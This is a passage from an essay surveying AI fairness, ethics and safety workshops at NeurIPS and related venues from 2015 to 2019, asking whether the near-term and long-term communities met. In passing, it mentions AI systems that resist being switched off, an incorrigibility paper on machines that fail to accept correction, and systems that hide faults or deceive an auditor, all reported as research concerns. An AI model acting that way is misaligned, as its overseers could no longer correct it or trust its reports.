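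The organisers thought AI research focused too narrowly on specific tasks. They wanted to consider non-human intelligence, find better ways of measuring intelligence, and decide which kinds of intelligence would most benefit society. The programme in *Kinds of intelligence* (2017), published by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, has a session for each aim.

| Session | Talks | Question for the panel |
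|---|---|---|
| The intelligence landscape, 2.05 pm | Lucia Jacobs on the evolution of navigation; Alison Gopnik on young children; Demis Hassabis, "Learning from first principles" | What can AI learn from other types of intelligent behaviour, and the other way round? |
| Mapping the intelligence landscape, 4.30 pm | Joshua Tenenbaum on why human-like AI matters; Gary Marcus, "The road to artificial general intelligence"; Katja Hofmann on video games and collaborative AI | How can researchers characterise intelligent systems and place human-like intelligence among them? |
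| The intelligence landscape society needs, 7.30 pm | Cynthia Dwork, "Fair questions"; David Runciman, "States, corporations, thinking machines" | Should researchers prioritise human-like AI or something different? |

The last panel brought the two agendas closest together. Dwork, who had sat on both the near-term and the long-term panels in 2015, gave a 35-minute talk with fairness in its title. She then joined Runciman and Ghahramani for a 40-minute panel on the direction of AI research as a whole. The organisers also planned to ask them whether researchers could agree on challenges and benchmarks for "beneficial AI", a phrase the safety community used often.

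Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, was interested in the difference between robots and artificial agents such as corporations, and in what happens to democracy when people hand decisions to machines. Comparing AI to corporations could be useful to both communities, because a corporation can harm people today, for instance by refusing them loans, and also pursues goals that its members and the public may struggle to control. The comparison is limited as a model of advanced AI, though, because corporations depend on employees who can refuse an order or report it.

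It is not known how far the panel pursued any of this. NIPS's *Should we prioritize research on human-like AI or something different* (2017) gives only the title and the three names. CBMM links to recordings of the talks and panels in the first two sessions, but for the third it has only slides from Dwork's talk and the closing remarks.

The speakers in the first two sessions said more about long-term AI, but mostly about how to build it. Marcus spoke about reaching general intelligence, and Tenenbaum argued for making machines more like people. Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting. CBMM lists him on the first panel, while NIPS's *What can we learn from types of intelligent behaviour* (2017) lists Sarah-Jane Allen in his place, so he may have left after his talk.

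Dwork was the only speaker with a record in fairness research, and no one on the programme worked mainly on long-term safety. None of the titles mentions controlling an advanced system, correcting its mistakes or making it share human aims. Researchers could discuss those problems in the Aligned AI workshop at the same conference.

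## The 2018 NeurIPS workshop on ethical, social and governance issues

In December 2018 the conference, now called NeurIPS, returned to Montreal, where FAT/ML had first met four years earlier. On Friday 7 December, nine organisers held a new one-day Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI. The title was broad enough to cover almost any concern about AI, from biased credit scores to systems that resist being switched off.

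The organisers began their abstract on NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* page with a short history of ethics. They wrote that for most of history people could do only a limited number of things, and slow trade and dispersed power limited the consequences. Now, they wrote, one decision can affect billions of people at once, and algorithms make many of the decisions. They asked, "What is the ethics of today and what will it be in the future?"

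The second half of that question could cover long-term safety, and so could the argument about scale, since people have less time to correct a mistake that happens everywhere at once. But the organisers applied that argument to decisions algorithms were already making.

### Three themes and a missing workshop

The abstract divides the subject into three themes:

- *Theory*: how different measures of fairness relate to and conflict with one another, and how fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and causality bear on ethical decisions.
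- *Tools and applications*: real cases where ethics affected a system's design, and tools for finding problems such as discrimination and feedback loops.
- *Regulation*: how companies were responding to the GDPR, which had come into force in May, and how the law could protect people without discouraging innovation.

The organisers widened the themes in their call for papers (*WESGAI-18*, NeurIPS 2018). They dropped the question about measures of fairness and asked what economics, social science, philosophy and law could contribute. They expanded regulation into "policy and governance", which also covered how algorithmic decisions affect existing laws and government structures. Under tools, they added the question of how to let outsiders audit a system without exposing its users' data.

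They also asked for the "fundamental principles" on which people might base an ethical approach to AI. A paper on value learning could have addressed this, but none of the questions in the call mentions safety, alignment or systems more capable than people. The organisers of the 2017 reliability workshop had listed value alignment by name, so safety researchers knew their papers were welcome there, which was unclear from the 2018 call.

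The organisers evidently wrote part of the abstract for the committee choosing the workshops. They called their workshop a "complement" to a proposal from FAT/ML, which would concentrate on fairness, transparency and accountability while theirs covered "some of the larger ethical issues". They were happy to link the two events, but both groups thought there was more than two days' worth of material.

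NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018) does not list FAT/ML among its 39 workshops. It is unclear whether the committee rejected FAT/ML or its organisers withdrew. The workshop on ethical, social and governance issues got only one of the two days its organisers wanted, and most of that day went to subjects they had expected to leave to FAT/ML.

### The organisers and a change of speakers

The call lists nine organisers without their affiliations. Ed Felten was a Princeton computer scientist who had worked in the Obama White House, Sendhil Mullainathan was an economist at the University of Chicago, and Chloé Bakalar was a political theorist. D. Sculley worked at Google, Sarah Bird at Microsoft and Isabel Kloumann at Facebook. Tiberio Caetano and Finn Lattimore belonged to the Gradient Institute, a new Australian non-profit for ethical AI. The ninth was Dario Garcia-Garcia.

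Felten had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Sculley had given two talks on engineering at the 2016 reliability workshop in Barcelona. None of the nine worked for a safety institute.

The call announced six invited speakers: Hannah Wallach and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez of the Max Planck Institute, the lawyer Jason Schultz of New York University and the AI Now Institute, and the law and technology scholar Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley. The workshop's final website, *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* (2018), lists Hoda Heidari of ETH Zurich and Roel Dobbe of Berkeley and AI Now in place of Schultz and Mulligan.

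This change weakened the third theme because it left no lawyer among the invited speakers, although Dobbe came from the same two institutions as the people who had left and spoke about accountability. Heidari was a computer scientist who drew on economics.

### The talks

| Time | Speaker or paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8.30 am | Jon Kleinberg | fairness and simple ranking rules |
| 9 am | Rich Caruana | opaque models in healthcare and criminal justice |
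| 9.30 am | Hoda Heidari | economic theories of distributive justice |
| 11.30 am | *BriarPatches* | hiding sensitive attributes in images |
| 11.50 am | *Temporal Aspects of Individual Fairness* | fairness between earlier and later decisions |
| 12.10 pm | *Explaining Explanations to Society* | explanations for non-experts |
| 2 pm | Hannah Wallach | what companies need to make systems fairer |
| 2.30 pm | Roel Dobbe | limits of fairness tools and certification |
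| 4.30 pm | Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez | assigning decisions to human experts |
| 5 pm | Discussion panel | not listed |

Kleinberg and Caruana disagreed, in effect, about interpretability. Kleinberg argued that favouring simple rules, for example because people can understand them, can make a ranking less equitable for disadvantaged groups. Suppose a college has 20 places left for 40 applicants with the same grades. Half of them had to work evenings to support their families, and 70% of these would succeed at the college, compared with 30% of the others. If the college considers evening work, it admits all 20 who did it and can expect 14 successes. If it considers only grades, it has to choose at random, so it admits about ten from each group and can expect ten successes. The simpler rule is therefore both less fair and less accurate.

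Caruana accepted that intelligible models can be less accurate, but thought the loss of accuracy was sometimes worth it. He presented a case in which an intelligible model had revealed surprising patterns in the data that would have made an opaque model dangerous to use. In his best-known example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed that care. Of the invited talks, this was the closest to the subject of the reliability workshops, since the model's predictions fail once the hospital acts on them.

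Heidari used measures of income inequality to quantify unfairness both between individuals and between groups. One such measure is

$$I=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2},$$

where μ is the average benefit people receive and σ² is its variance. As an illustration, suppose a correct decision on a loan counts as a benefit of 1, an undeserved loan as 2 and a wrongful refusal as 0. A lender decides correctly on eight of ten applicants and wrongly refuses two. The average is 0.8, the variance is 0.16 and *I* is 0.125. If both of the wrongly refused applicants belong to the same group of five, that group's average benefit is 0.6 and the other group's is 1. Replacing each person's benefit with the group average gives an inequality of about 0.031, or a quarter of the total. The other three-quarters lies within the first group, between the people the lender refused wrongly and those it treated correctly. A check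 that compares only group averages would miss it.

Wallach reported on 35 interviews with machine learning practitioners, from 19 teams at ten companies, and an anonymous survey of 267 people. She compared the problems they faced with the solutions academics offered, and found that the two matched in some areas but not in others. Wallach had spoken at FAT/ML in 2014, and her presence showed that this event represented the fairness community much better than the 2015 symposium had.

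Dobbe was more critical of the field. He said that companies were marketing poorly validated tools as quick fixes for bias, while the engineering body IEEE and others were developing certificates for systems. He warned that together these could reduce accountability to a "checkbox recipe". He proposed algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects in the setting where it will be used. He raised the question of power, which the reliability workshops had left out. Dobbe spoke again in 2019, at the workshop on translating between fairness, ethics and safety.

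Gomez-Rodriguez wanted to improve human decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, by choosing which expert gets which case. Suppose judge A errs in 10% of theft cases and 30% of drug cases, and judge B errs in 20% of both. With one case of each kind, giving A the theft case and B the drug case produces 0.3 expected errors, and the reverse produces 0.5. Random assignment averages 0.4. An actual court would have to learn these rates, so his method sometimes assigns cases partly to find out more about the judges. The organisers of the 2017 reliability workshop had also asked how to handle "suboptimal" humans, but they meant people who use or supervise a machine.

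### The contributed papers

Contributed papers are the best place to find subjects that the organisers had not planned. The organisers accepted papers of up to four pages, which authors could also publish elsewhere, and chose three for talks.

*BriarPatches* describes a patch that users can add to an image to hide sensitive attributes, such as gender, from a model someone else has trained. The patch pushes the model towards equal rates of favourable decisions for each group. It works much like an adversarial example, but it benefits the person in the picture. Users don't need the cooperation of the model's owner, so they can apply the patch even when the owner is willing to accept unfair decisions, although the owner could presumably retrain the model to ignore it.

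*Temporal Aspects of Individual Fairness* extends the principle of similar treatment, from Dwork and others, to decisions made at different times. A lender learns over time who repays, so it may want to treat today's applicants differently from last year's. Under "fairness-across-time", each decision must be fair relative to both past and future ones. Under "fairness-in-hindsight", only past decisions count, so a lender could become more generous as it learns. With fairness-in-hindsight, the lender's average loss relative to a fully informed lender can shrink to zero in the long run, while with fairness-across-time it may never disappear.

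*Explaining Explanations to Society* distinguishes explanations that help experts debug a system from those that help outsiders trust it, check it or comply with the law. LeCun and Liang had argued over much the same distinction in 2015.

### Whether long-term safety took part

The six invited and three contributed talks all concern fairness, interpretability or accountability in systems that people already used or could soon use. None of their titles or abstracts mentions value alignment, advanced AI or the control of more capable systems, so it would be misleading to describe the workshop as a mixture of near-term concerns and long-term safety. The organisers and speakers brought in economics and political theory as well as computer science.

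Some parts of the day could still change this picture:

| Evidence that would count | What the programme shows |
|---|---|
| An organiser or invited speaker known for work on long-term safety | None of the nine organisers or six speakers |
| A paper on a subject such as value learning or reward hacking | None of the three talks; no titles for the posters |
| A panel question about advanced AI | No question or panellists listed |

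The workshop had two 70-minute poster sessions. NeurIPS's *Posters 1* (2018) lists eleven presenters, including Leilani Gilpin, who worked on explanations, and Flavio Calmon, who worked on fairness. None was known for long-term safety. NeurIPS's *Posters 2* (2018) lists no one, and neither does NeurIPS's *Discussion Panel* (2018), the page for the closing session. A safety researcher may have presented a poster in the afternoon or asked the panel a question. One poster on safety would show that the call had reached the safety community, but it would hardly make the programme mixed.

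The organisers could have found suitable papers, since the AI, Ethics and Society conference (AIES) had held one session on value alignment and another on bias and fairness earlier that year. AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)* lists Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", on machines that fail to accept correction. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at first, as in the off-switch research. AIES had papers from both groups, though the separate sessions do not show that the groups talked to each other.

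In 2019, the organisers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, invited researchers on value alignment, fairness and security, among other fields. They explicitly linked present and future problems, arguing that current ones, including bias and badly chosen objectives, were likely to get worse as systems became more advanced. This argument gives fairness researchers a reason to care about future systems, and the Montreal organisers offered nothing similar.

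### AI for Social Good

The conference's other broad workshop on society, AI for Social Good, took place the next day. According to the abstract in NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2018), its organisers took their subjects from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, including health, education, agriculture, democracy and economic inequality. The eighteen organisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They were mainly interested in how machine learning could benefit society, whereas Friday's organisers had concentrated on the harm it could cause.

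Nonprofits could take part without writing a research paper, because the organisers accepted two-page proposals for round-table discussion as well as four-page papers. NeurIPS's *AI for social good* lists practical results the organisers hoped for, including a data-sharing platform and an agreement with technology companies to support staff sabbaticals at social organisations.

The programme published by AI for Social Good includes talks on diagnosing crop disease with smartphones in Africa, planning campaigns against malaria, and predicting relapse in people with drug addiction. Over lunch, the cellist Yo-Yo Ma took part in a demonstration with a headset that records brain activity.

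Harms were also discussed. In an announcement on the University of Waterloo's *AI for Social Good* (2018) page, a co-organiser mentioned preparing for "pitfalls and risks". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, joined a panel on bias with Brittny Saunders of New York City's Commission on Human Rights. Jonnie Penn, a historian of science, facilitated an earlier session that included Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, a trade union federation, and John Havens, who directed the IEEE's initiative on ethical AI. The day before, in another room, Dobbe had criticised the IEEE's certification work.

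The final panel was about what makes AI "good" and why companies and universities might pursue it, a question as open as Friday's. The panellists' biographies mention healthcare, autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The programme does not mention superhuman AI or keeping advanced systems under control.

### Where the reliability organisers went

Long-term safety does not appear in the title of any 2018 NeurIPS workshop or in the conference's summary of it. By contrast, the 2017 conference had the Aligned AI workshop, and the Future of Life Institute had reported that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

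Several people from the reliability workshops were still organising workshops, but on narrower subjects. Jacob Steinhardt, who had run all three reliability workshops, co-organised one on security in machine learning. Its organisers planned to connect security with accountability, formal verification and the social side of misuse. Adrian Weller helped run a workshop on privacy. Anca Dragan helped organise one on transport, where one question was how to decide whether a system is safe enough to deploy. She also spoke at a workshop on imitation learning, in which machines learn by watching people. That method is close to value learning, but the organisers wanted robots that behave safely around people without being too cautious to be useful.

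The workshop on causal learning linked fairness and reliability most clearly. Its organisers wrote that models often learn spurious correlations more easily than the task itself, which leads to "unreliable or unfair predictions". None of the three reliability calls had mentioned fairness. Manuela Veloso, who had received an FLI grant in 2015, helped to organise a workshop on fairness, explainability, accuracy and privacy in finance.

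The workshops on security, causal learning and finance ran at the same time as the ethics workshop on Friday, so attendees interested in several of these subjects had to choose one or move between rooms. Caruana was also co-organising a workshop that day on poor research practice in machine learning.

The conference's categories may have discouraged safety papers. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, reports that NeurIPS listed fairness as an application area in 2018 and did not add a separate topic covering AI safety, fairness and privacy until 2020. Researchers could still submit safety papers under technical headings, so the categories are better evidence of what the conference recognised as a field than of what researchers were doing.

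Safety researchers held their own informal "unconference" in 2018, where participants chose the topics. It was not listed as an official workshop, so fairness researchers browsing the conference programme would not have come across it.

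## The 2019 NeurIPS workshop on translating between fairness, ethics and safety

On Friday 13 December 2019, six organisers ran a one-day workshop at NeurIPS in Vancouver to explore why researchers on fairness, ethics and safety found it so hard to work together. The title, "Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics", does not mention safety, but the abstract by Rubinov, Kondor and colleagues names AI safety alongside the other two fields.

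Igor Rubinov, Alexa Hagerty and Emanuel Moss were anthropologists. Risi Kondor and Manfred Warmuth were machine learning researchers, and Jack Poulson had resigned from Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China. None of the six was known for research on long-term safety.

### Why the fields misunderstand one another

Rubinov and colleagues observed that people discuss the effects of deep learning within several "conceptual frames". Questions about fairness resemble questions about safety but are not the same, and both overlap with questions about ethics. Each field also draws on a different mix of disciplines, including applied mathematics, analytic philosophy, law and the social sciences. People from different disciplines understand the same word in different senses, which the organisers called "linguistic slippage", and so misunderstand each other. The organisers thought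 these misunderstandings prevented useful collaboration and left engineers and policymakers with incompatible accounts of the problem. They proposed translating between the fields to address this.

"Bias" is one such word. A statistician calls a prediction biased if it is wrong on average in one direction, while a sociologist calls a system biased if it treats a group unjustly. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest half of the offenders there and a quarter of those in the second, which gives arrest rates of 5% and 2.5%. A model that predicts exactly those rates is statistically unbiased as a forecast of arrests. But it rates people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend no more often, so the sociologist calls it biased.

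Both of them are right. If an engineer responds to the sociologist by collecting more arrest records, the model will produce the same two numbers more precisely. A translator could help by asking whether the model should predict arrests or offences. That would clear up the misunderstanding, but no translation would settle the disagreement between the residents and a police force that is happy with forecasts of arrests.

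The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause the same trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a careers guide by AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He defines near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

### A day of panels

The organisers planned to put technical and non-technical researchers from the different fields on the same panels.

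| Time | Session | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.15 am | Invited talk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 8.45 am | Panel: Approaches to Understanding AI | Bengio, Roel Dobbe, Madeleine Elish, Joshua Kroll, Jacob Metcalf; moderator Jack Poulson |
| 9.45 am | Activity: Spectrogram | Emanuel Moss |
| 10.30 am | Panel: Detecting and Documenting AI Impacts | Melissa Roman, Alexa Hagerty, Fabian Rogers, Friederike Schuur, Jacob Snow; moderator Elish |
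| 11.30 am | Panel: Responsibilities | Alex Hanna, Been Kim, Liz O'Sullivan, Schuur, Andrew Smart; moderator Metcalf |
| 2 pm | Interview | Meredith Whittaker; interviewer Mona Sloane |
| 2.45 pm | Panel: Global Implications | Eirini Malliaraki, Poulson, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Sloane; moderator Hagerty |
| 4.30 pm | Panel: Solutions | Roman, Lily Hu, Brandeis Marshall, Rogers, Schuur; moderator Moss |

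The "spectrogram" was probably the exercise in which people stand along a line to show how much they agree with a statement. The exercise would have suited a workshop about disagreement, but it had only fifteen minutes.

The organisers had also promised invited and contributed talks on the latest technical approaches to fairness and safety. The schedule lists one talk, an untitled half-hour by Bengio, and no contributed talks. Several panellists could have spoken about technical work on fairness or interpretability. Kroll had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Kim had helped run the 2016 workshop on interpretability. It is much harder to find anyone listed who could have covered technical approaches to safety.

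Bengio is the most likely candidate because since 2023 he has been one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI, but his work in 2019 was different. That same month, in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, Luccioni and Bengio (2019) told machine learning practitioners that much existing research had concentrated on ethical principles. They wanted to discuss both the potential and the risks of machine learning, but put more weight on inspiring people to use it for beneficial ends. This was close to the aim of the AI for Social Good workshop, which Bengio had helped to organise the year before. Judging by his record up to the day of the talk, he was sympathetic to the safety community but not part of it.

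The longest individual session was *A Conversation with Meredith Whittaker* (Sloane and Whittaker, 2019), which had a 45-minute slot after lunch. Falling Walls' *Meredith Whittaker* (2019) describes her as co-founder and co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University. That spring, she and Kate Crawford, the institute's other founder, had argued on a podcast that people should talk less about far-off superintelligence and more about what AI was already doing in education, policing and hiring. Gotcha Mobi's *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* reproduces an article about the podcast. Many people at the workshop probably agreed with her, and the schedule includes nobody likely to argue with her.

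The panels' written questions leave some room for long-term safety. NeurIPS's *Detecting and Documenting AI Impacts* mentions discrimination and "automated inequality", but also effects that are hard to anticipate and technologies that people can use for good or harm. In *Global implications*, Malliaraki, Poulson and colleagues (2019) planned to ask whether any claim about AI's implications holds everywhere in the world. A safety researcher could have answered that a superhuman system outside human control would affect every country, but nobody on that panel worked on long-term safety.

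No written account of the discussions is known, though NeurIPS's *Approaches to Understanding AI* (2019) is a video page for the opening panel. A panelist or audience member may have raised advanced AI, but judging by the schedule, the workshop reversed the imbalance of the 2015 symposium, where the safety community was well represented and the fairness community was almost absent.

The organisers did widen the discussion by including Snow, a civil liberties lawyer, and Rogers, a tenant in Brooklyn who had campaigned against his landlord's plan to install facial recognition. Rogers spoke on two panels as one of the people whom these systems affect. At the earlier events, lawyers, economists and computer scientists had mostly spoken on their behalf.

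One of the organisers' aims was to move beyond each field's "toy" problems to real cases, which may have made it harder to include long-term safety. Their example of a toy problem in fairness was scoring people's risk of reoffending. For ethics, it was the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. For safety, it was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone told it to make them.

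These three examples are not equivalent. Courts use risk scores, so a fairness researcher who gives up the textbook version still has plenty of real cases to study. No superhuman machine exists, so a safety researcher who accepts the same rule has to discuss current systems and leave out the part of the subject that sets it apart from the others.

### Arguments for joint work

The workshop's complaint had already appeared in print. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people could take actions that address both short-term and long-term threats from AI. Seth Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, so he came to the subject from the long-term side. He developed the argument in a journal article, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018).

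Baum calls the two sides futurists and presentists, and each includes people who care mainly about consequences and people who care mainly about the science. Some futurists mainly want to build a general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, anything that changes the long run matters enormously. Most presentists are researchers who dislike speculation they cannot test, and some also fear for their reputations. Other presentists are concerned about the people whom existing systems harm.

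Baum proposes a division between "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. He then describes three projects on which presentist and futurist societalists could cooperate without compromise. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could do technical research that is useful at any level of capability, such as the programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, had said in an interview that the programme made the distinction between near-term and long-term unnecessary. The two groups could also work on policy, because officials and lawyers who learn to regulate today's systems will be better prepared for later ones.

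The argument about norms is the most ambitious. Baum expects them to last, so that researchers used to asking about consequences will still ask when the AI now considered long-term becomes near-term. He compares these norms to those against slavery and racism. The comparison seems generous, since laws and mass movements enforced those norms, whereas AI researchers often work for companies competing to release products.

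Baum also advises emphasising near-term issues such as discrimination, because AI researchers more readily accept that they matter. He expects some of the people this attracts to become concerned about future generations. This may be good tactics, but a fairness researcher could reasonably resent an alliance that uses concern about discrimination partly to recruit people to another cause.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led two Cambridge institutes that had sponsored several of the earlier events, made a shorter case in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they called the split into two camps a mistake and thought the connections between the two perspectives deserved more attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote their definitions, in which near-term challenges involve "fairly clear players and parameters" and longer-term concerns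 are "less certain". These definitions suggest one connection. If certainty is part of the difference, studying a concern's early forms can move it from one category to the other.

Prunkl and Whittlestone agree that researchers should cooperate, but they object to describing them as two sides with a gap between them. Connecting two camps would leave out most of their chart, which plots research by the AI capabilities and the effects it concerns. They place AI Now's work at current systems and immediate effects, and that of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at Oxford, at distant effects but across a wide range of capabilities.

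Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask why people's priorities differ, and their answers imply a limit to what translation can achieve. Someone who believes that society should help its worst-off members first will probably work on social justice whatever the forecasts about AI, while someone who expects sudden progress in AI will think it urgent to prepare. Even if these two people understood each other perfectly, they would still choose different work, though they would know what they disagreed about. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that conferences and workshops could host debates of this kind. Minding the Gap could have held one, but its organisers listed nobody to argue the other side.

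*Bridging the Gap* (2021) suggests that the two communities could cooperate through an incompletely theorised agreement, a concept from law in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, fairness and safety researchers could both support a law requiring an independent audit before a company releases an AI system, without accepting each other's view of the future. Fairness researchers would want the auditor to compare error rates between groups, and safety researchers would want to know whether people can reliably shut the system down. The agreement could break down, though, if the auditor had the time or money for only one of the two tests.

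### Distraction and dilution

The main objection from the near-term side is that talk of superintelligence takes attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. Baum quotes a 2016 newspaper article by Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She complained that they had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences.

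The part about money depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Musk paid for FLI's grants because he feared superintelligence, and it is far from clear that he would otherwise have supported research on discrimination. Funders concerned with the far future also sometimes supported discussion of discrimination. Two such institutes helped pay for the 2016 law symposium, where Aaron Roth and Krishna Gummadi spoke on the subject.

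The point about attention is harder to dismiss, because conferences have a fixed number of rooms and hours, and newspapers have limited space. The organisers of the 2015 symposium spent most of their evening on human-level AI and left discrimination off their list of near-term issues. Joint events do not automatically solve this problem, because organisers still have to divide the time.

Some people also worry that speculation resembling science fiction could discredit the wider effort to develop AI responsibly, a possibility raised in *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality*, a sponsored article in Prospect. The reliability workshops had addressed this fairly well by inviting short technical papers that did not depend on any forecast.

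The long-term side can object that this present-day framing leaves out what makes the long-term problem difficult. A company can repair an unfair hiring model once people complain, but it may be unable to repair a system that hides its faults, the case that worried Taylor and colleagues. If the two communities fund only research that is useful to both, they may never fund research on that problem. The same objection can be made to Baum's "timeless" technical research and to the workshop's preference for real cases.

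Baum writes that futurists who judge everything by its long-term effects may regard racial bias in sentencing as unimportant next to a machine that could transform civilisation. He finds this ironic, because their view rests on the same belief in equality that leads other people to oppose the bias. Another difficulty, then, is that these futurists have only tactical reasons for joint work, and fairness researchers would be right to be wary of them.

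One reply is to study the next 5 to 15 years, when effects are close enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends this after criticising both kinds of research. It argues that near-term research tends to react to scandals, such as racial bias in parole scores, and becomes less adequate as the stakes rise, while long-term research is often too abstract to guide current decisions. One of its examples, fake online personas that use advanced language models, has proved relevant. But this only partly answers the objection about dilution, since a problem that arises only with superhuman systems may lie outside that period.

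*Bridging the Gap* answers both objections better, because it proposes cooperation only on selected projects. Safety researchers can join a campaign for audits and still spend most of their time on systems that might deceive an auditor, and fairness researchers can join without endorsing any claim about superintelligence.

In 2025, Roytburg and Miller argued again for joint work, under a title very like the workshop's. They argue that safety and ethics researchers disagree even about what "alignment" should mean, and they recommend shared benchmarks, mixed methods and meetings between the two fields' institutions. A meeting can go ahead with one of the groups missing, as it did in Vancouver. A shared benchmark might achieve more, because two groups that report results on the same test have to agree on what it measures.

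## Speakers, organisers and audiences compared

The five tests distinguish between several ways a meeting of two communities can fail. The ten events from 2015 to 2019 did fairly poorly on them.

| Event | Both topics on the programme | Speakers from both communities | People speaking on the other community's subject | Authors or attendees from both | Joint work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
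| Algorithms Among Us, December 2015 | yes | only if Dwork counts | Dwork, on two panels | unknown | none known |
| Reliable Machine Learning, June 2016 | in part | unknown | unknown | unknown | none known |
| Machine Learning and the Law, December 2016 | no, near-term only | only if Weller counts | none known | unknown | Gummadi and Weller, 2018 |
| People and machines, December 2016 | no, near-term only | no | none known | unknown | none known |
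| Reliable Machine Learning, December 2016 | in part | no | none known | safety authors, no known fairness authors | Dragan, Milli and Hardt, 2019 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, August 2017 | in part | unknown | unknown | unknown | Milli, Dragan and Hardt, 2019 |
| Kinds of Intelligence, December 2017 | in part | only if Dwork and Hassabis count | Dwork, on the last panel | unknown | none known |
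| Ethical, Social and Governance Issues, December 2018 | no, near-term only | no | none known | fairness authors, no known safety authors | none known |
| AI for Social Good, December 2018 | no, near-term only | no | none known | unknown | none known |
| Minding the Gap, December 2019 | in the abstract, not the schedule | only if Bengio counts | none known | unknown | none known |

"In part" means that an event left out a major topic. The reliability workshops did not cover discrimination, privacy or jobs, and Kinds of Intelligence did not cover the control of advanced systems.

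Only the 2015 symposium clearly passes the first test, and no event passes the second without help from a borderline person.

### Counting the speakers

How much that help matters depends on how people are sorted into communities. A narrow count includes people in a community only if they worked mainly on its subject by the date of the event. A broad count includes anyone with a single link to the community, such as a grant, a paper or talk on its subject, or a place at one of its meetings. The counts below leave out people who only moderated. They also leave out the two ICML workshops, whose speakers are mostly unknown, and AI for Social Good, which was mainly about beneficial uses of machine learning.

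| Event | Known speakers | Fairness, narrow | Fairness, broad | Safety, narrow | Safety, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms Among Us, 2015 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Machine Learning and the Law, 2016 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| People and machines, 2016 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable Machine Learning, December 2016 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kinds of Intelligence, 2017 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
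| Ethical, Social and Governance Issues, 2018 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Minding the Gap, 2019 | 21 | at least 7 | up to 20 | 0 | 1 |

In the 2015 row, Bostrom and Mallah are the two clear members of the safety community. The broad count adds Liang and Dietterich, who had FLI grants, and Brynjolfsson and Legg, who had been at the Puerto Rico conference. Conn mentions that Legg had also won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Dwork counts as a fairness researcher only under the broad rule, because her main field was privacy.

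The seven events had 67 different speakers in total. On the narrow count, two belonged to the safety community and at least eleven to the fairness community, and no event had speakers from both. On the broad count, four events had speakers from both, but each had only one speaker from the smaller group, and reclassifying that person as belonging to neither would leave only one community represented. That person was Dwork at the 2015 symposium, Weller at the law symposium and Bengio in Vancouver. Kinds of Intelligence had one speaker from each community, Dwork and Hassabis.

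The lists also differ slightly between sources. Minding the Gap's *Workshop Summary* lists Melissa Roman on the closing panel in Vancouver. NeurIPS's *Solutions* (2019), the conference's page for that panel, lists Fitzroy Christian and Risi Kondor in her place. Neither version adds anyone from the safety community.

Reclassifying interpretability work as safety research has more effect. Roytburg and Miller include "interpretability", "explainability" and "distributional shift" among their safety keywords. By that list, Caruana, Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez count as safety researchers, and the 2018 and 2019 workshops look mixed, although the talks themselves are the same.

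*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), by contrast, treats the reliability and explanation of narrow systems as a separate category. Caruana and nearly all the speakers at the reliability workshop in Barcelona would then belong to neither community. This scheme suits these events better, and I think most people who were there would agree, since Caruana's pneumonia model had nothing to do with superhuman machines.

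### The people who came back

Twelve people had a role at more than one of the ten events.

| Person | Events | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | 6 | organiser of the 2015 symposium, all three reliability workshops, the law symposium and Kinds of Intelligence |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 3 | organiser of all three reliability workshops |
| Percy Liang | 3 | speaker in 2015, organiser of both 2016 reliability workshops |
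| Thomas Dietterich | 2 | speaker in 2015, organiser in June 2016 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2 | organiser and author in December 2016, organiser in 2017 |
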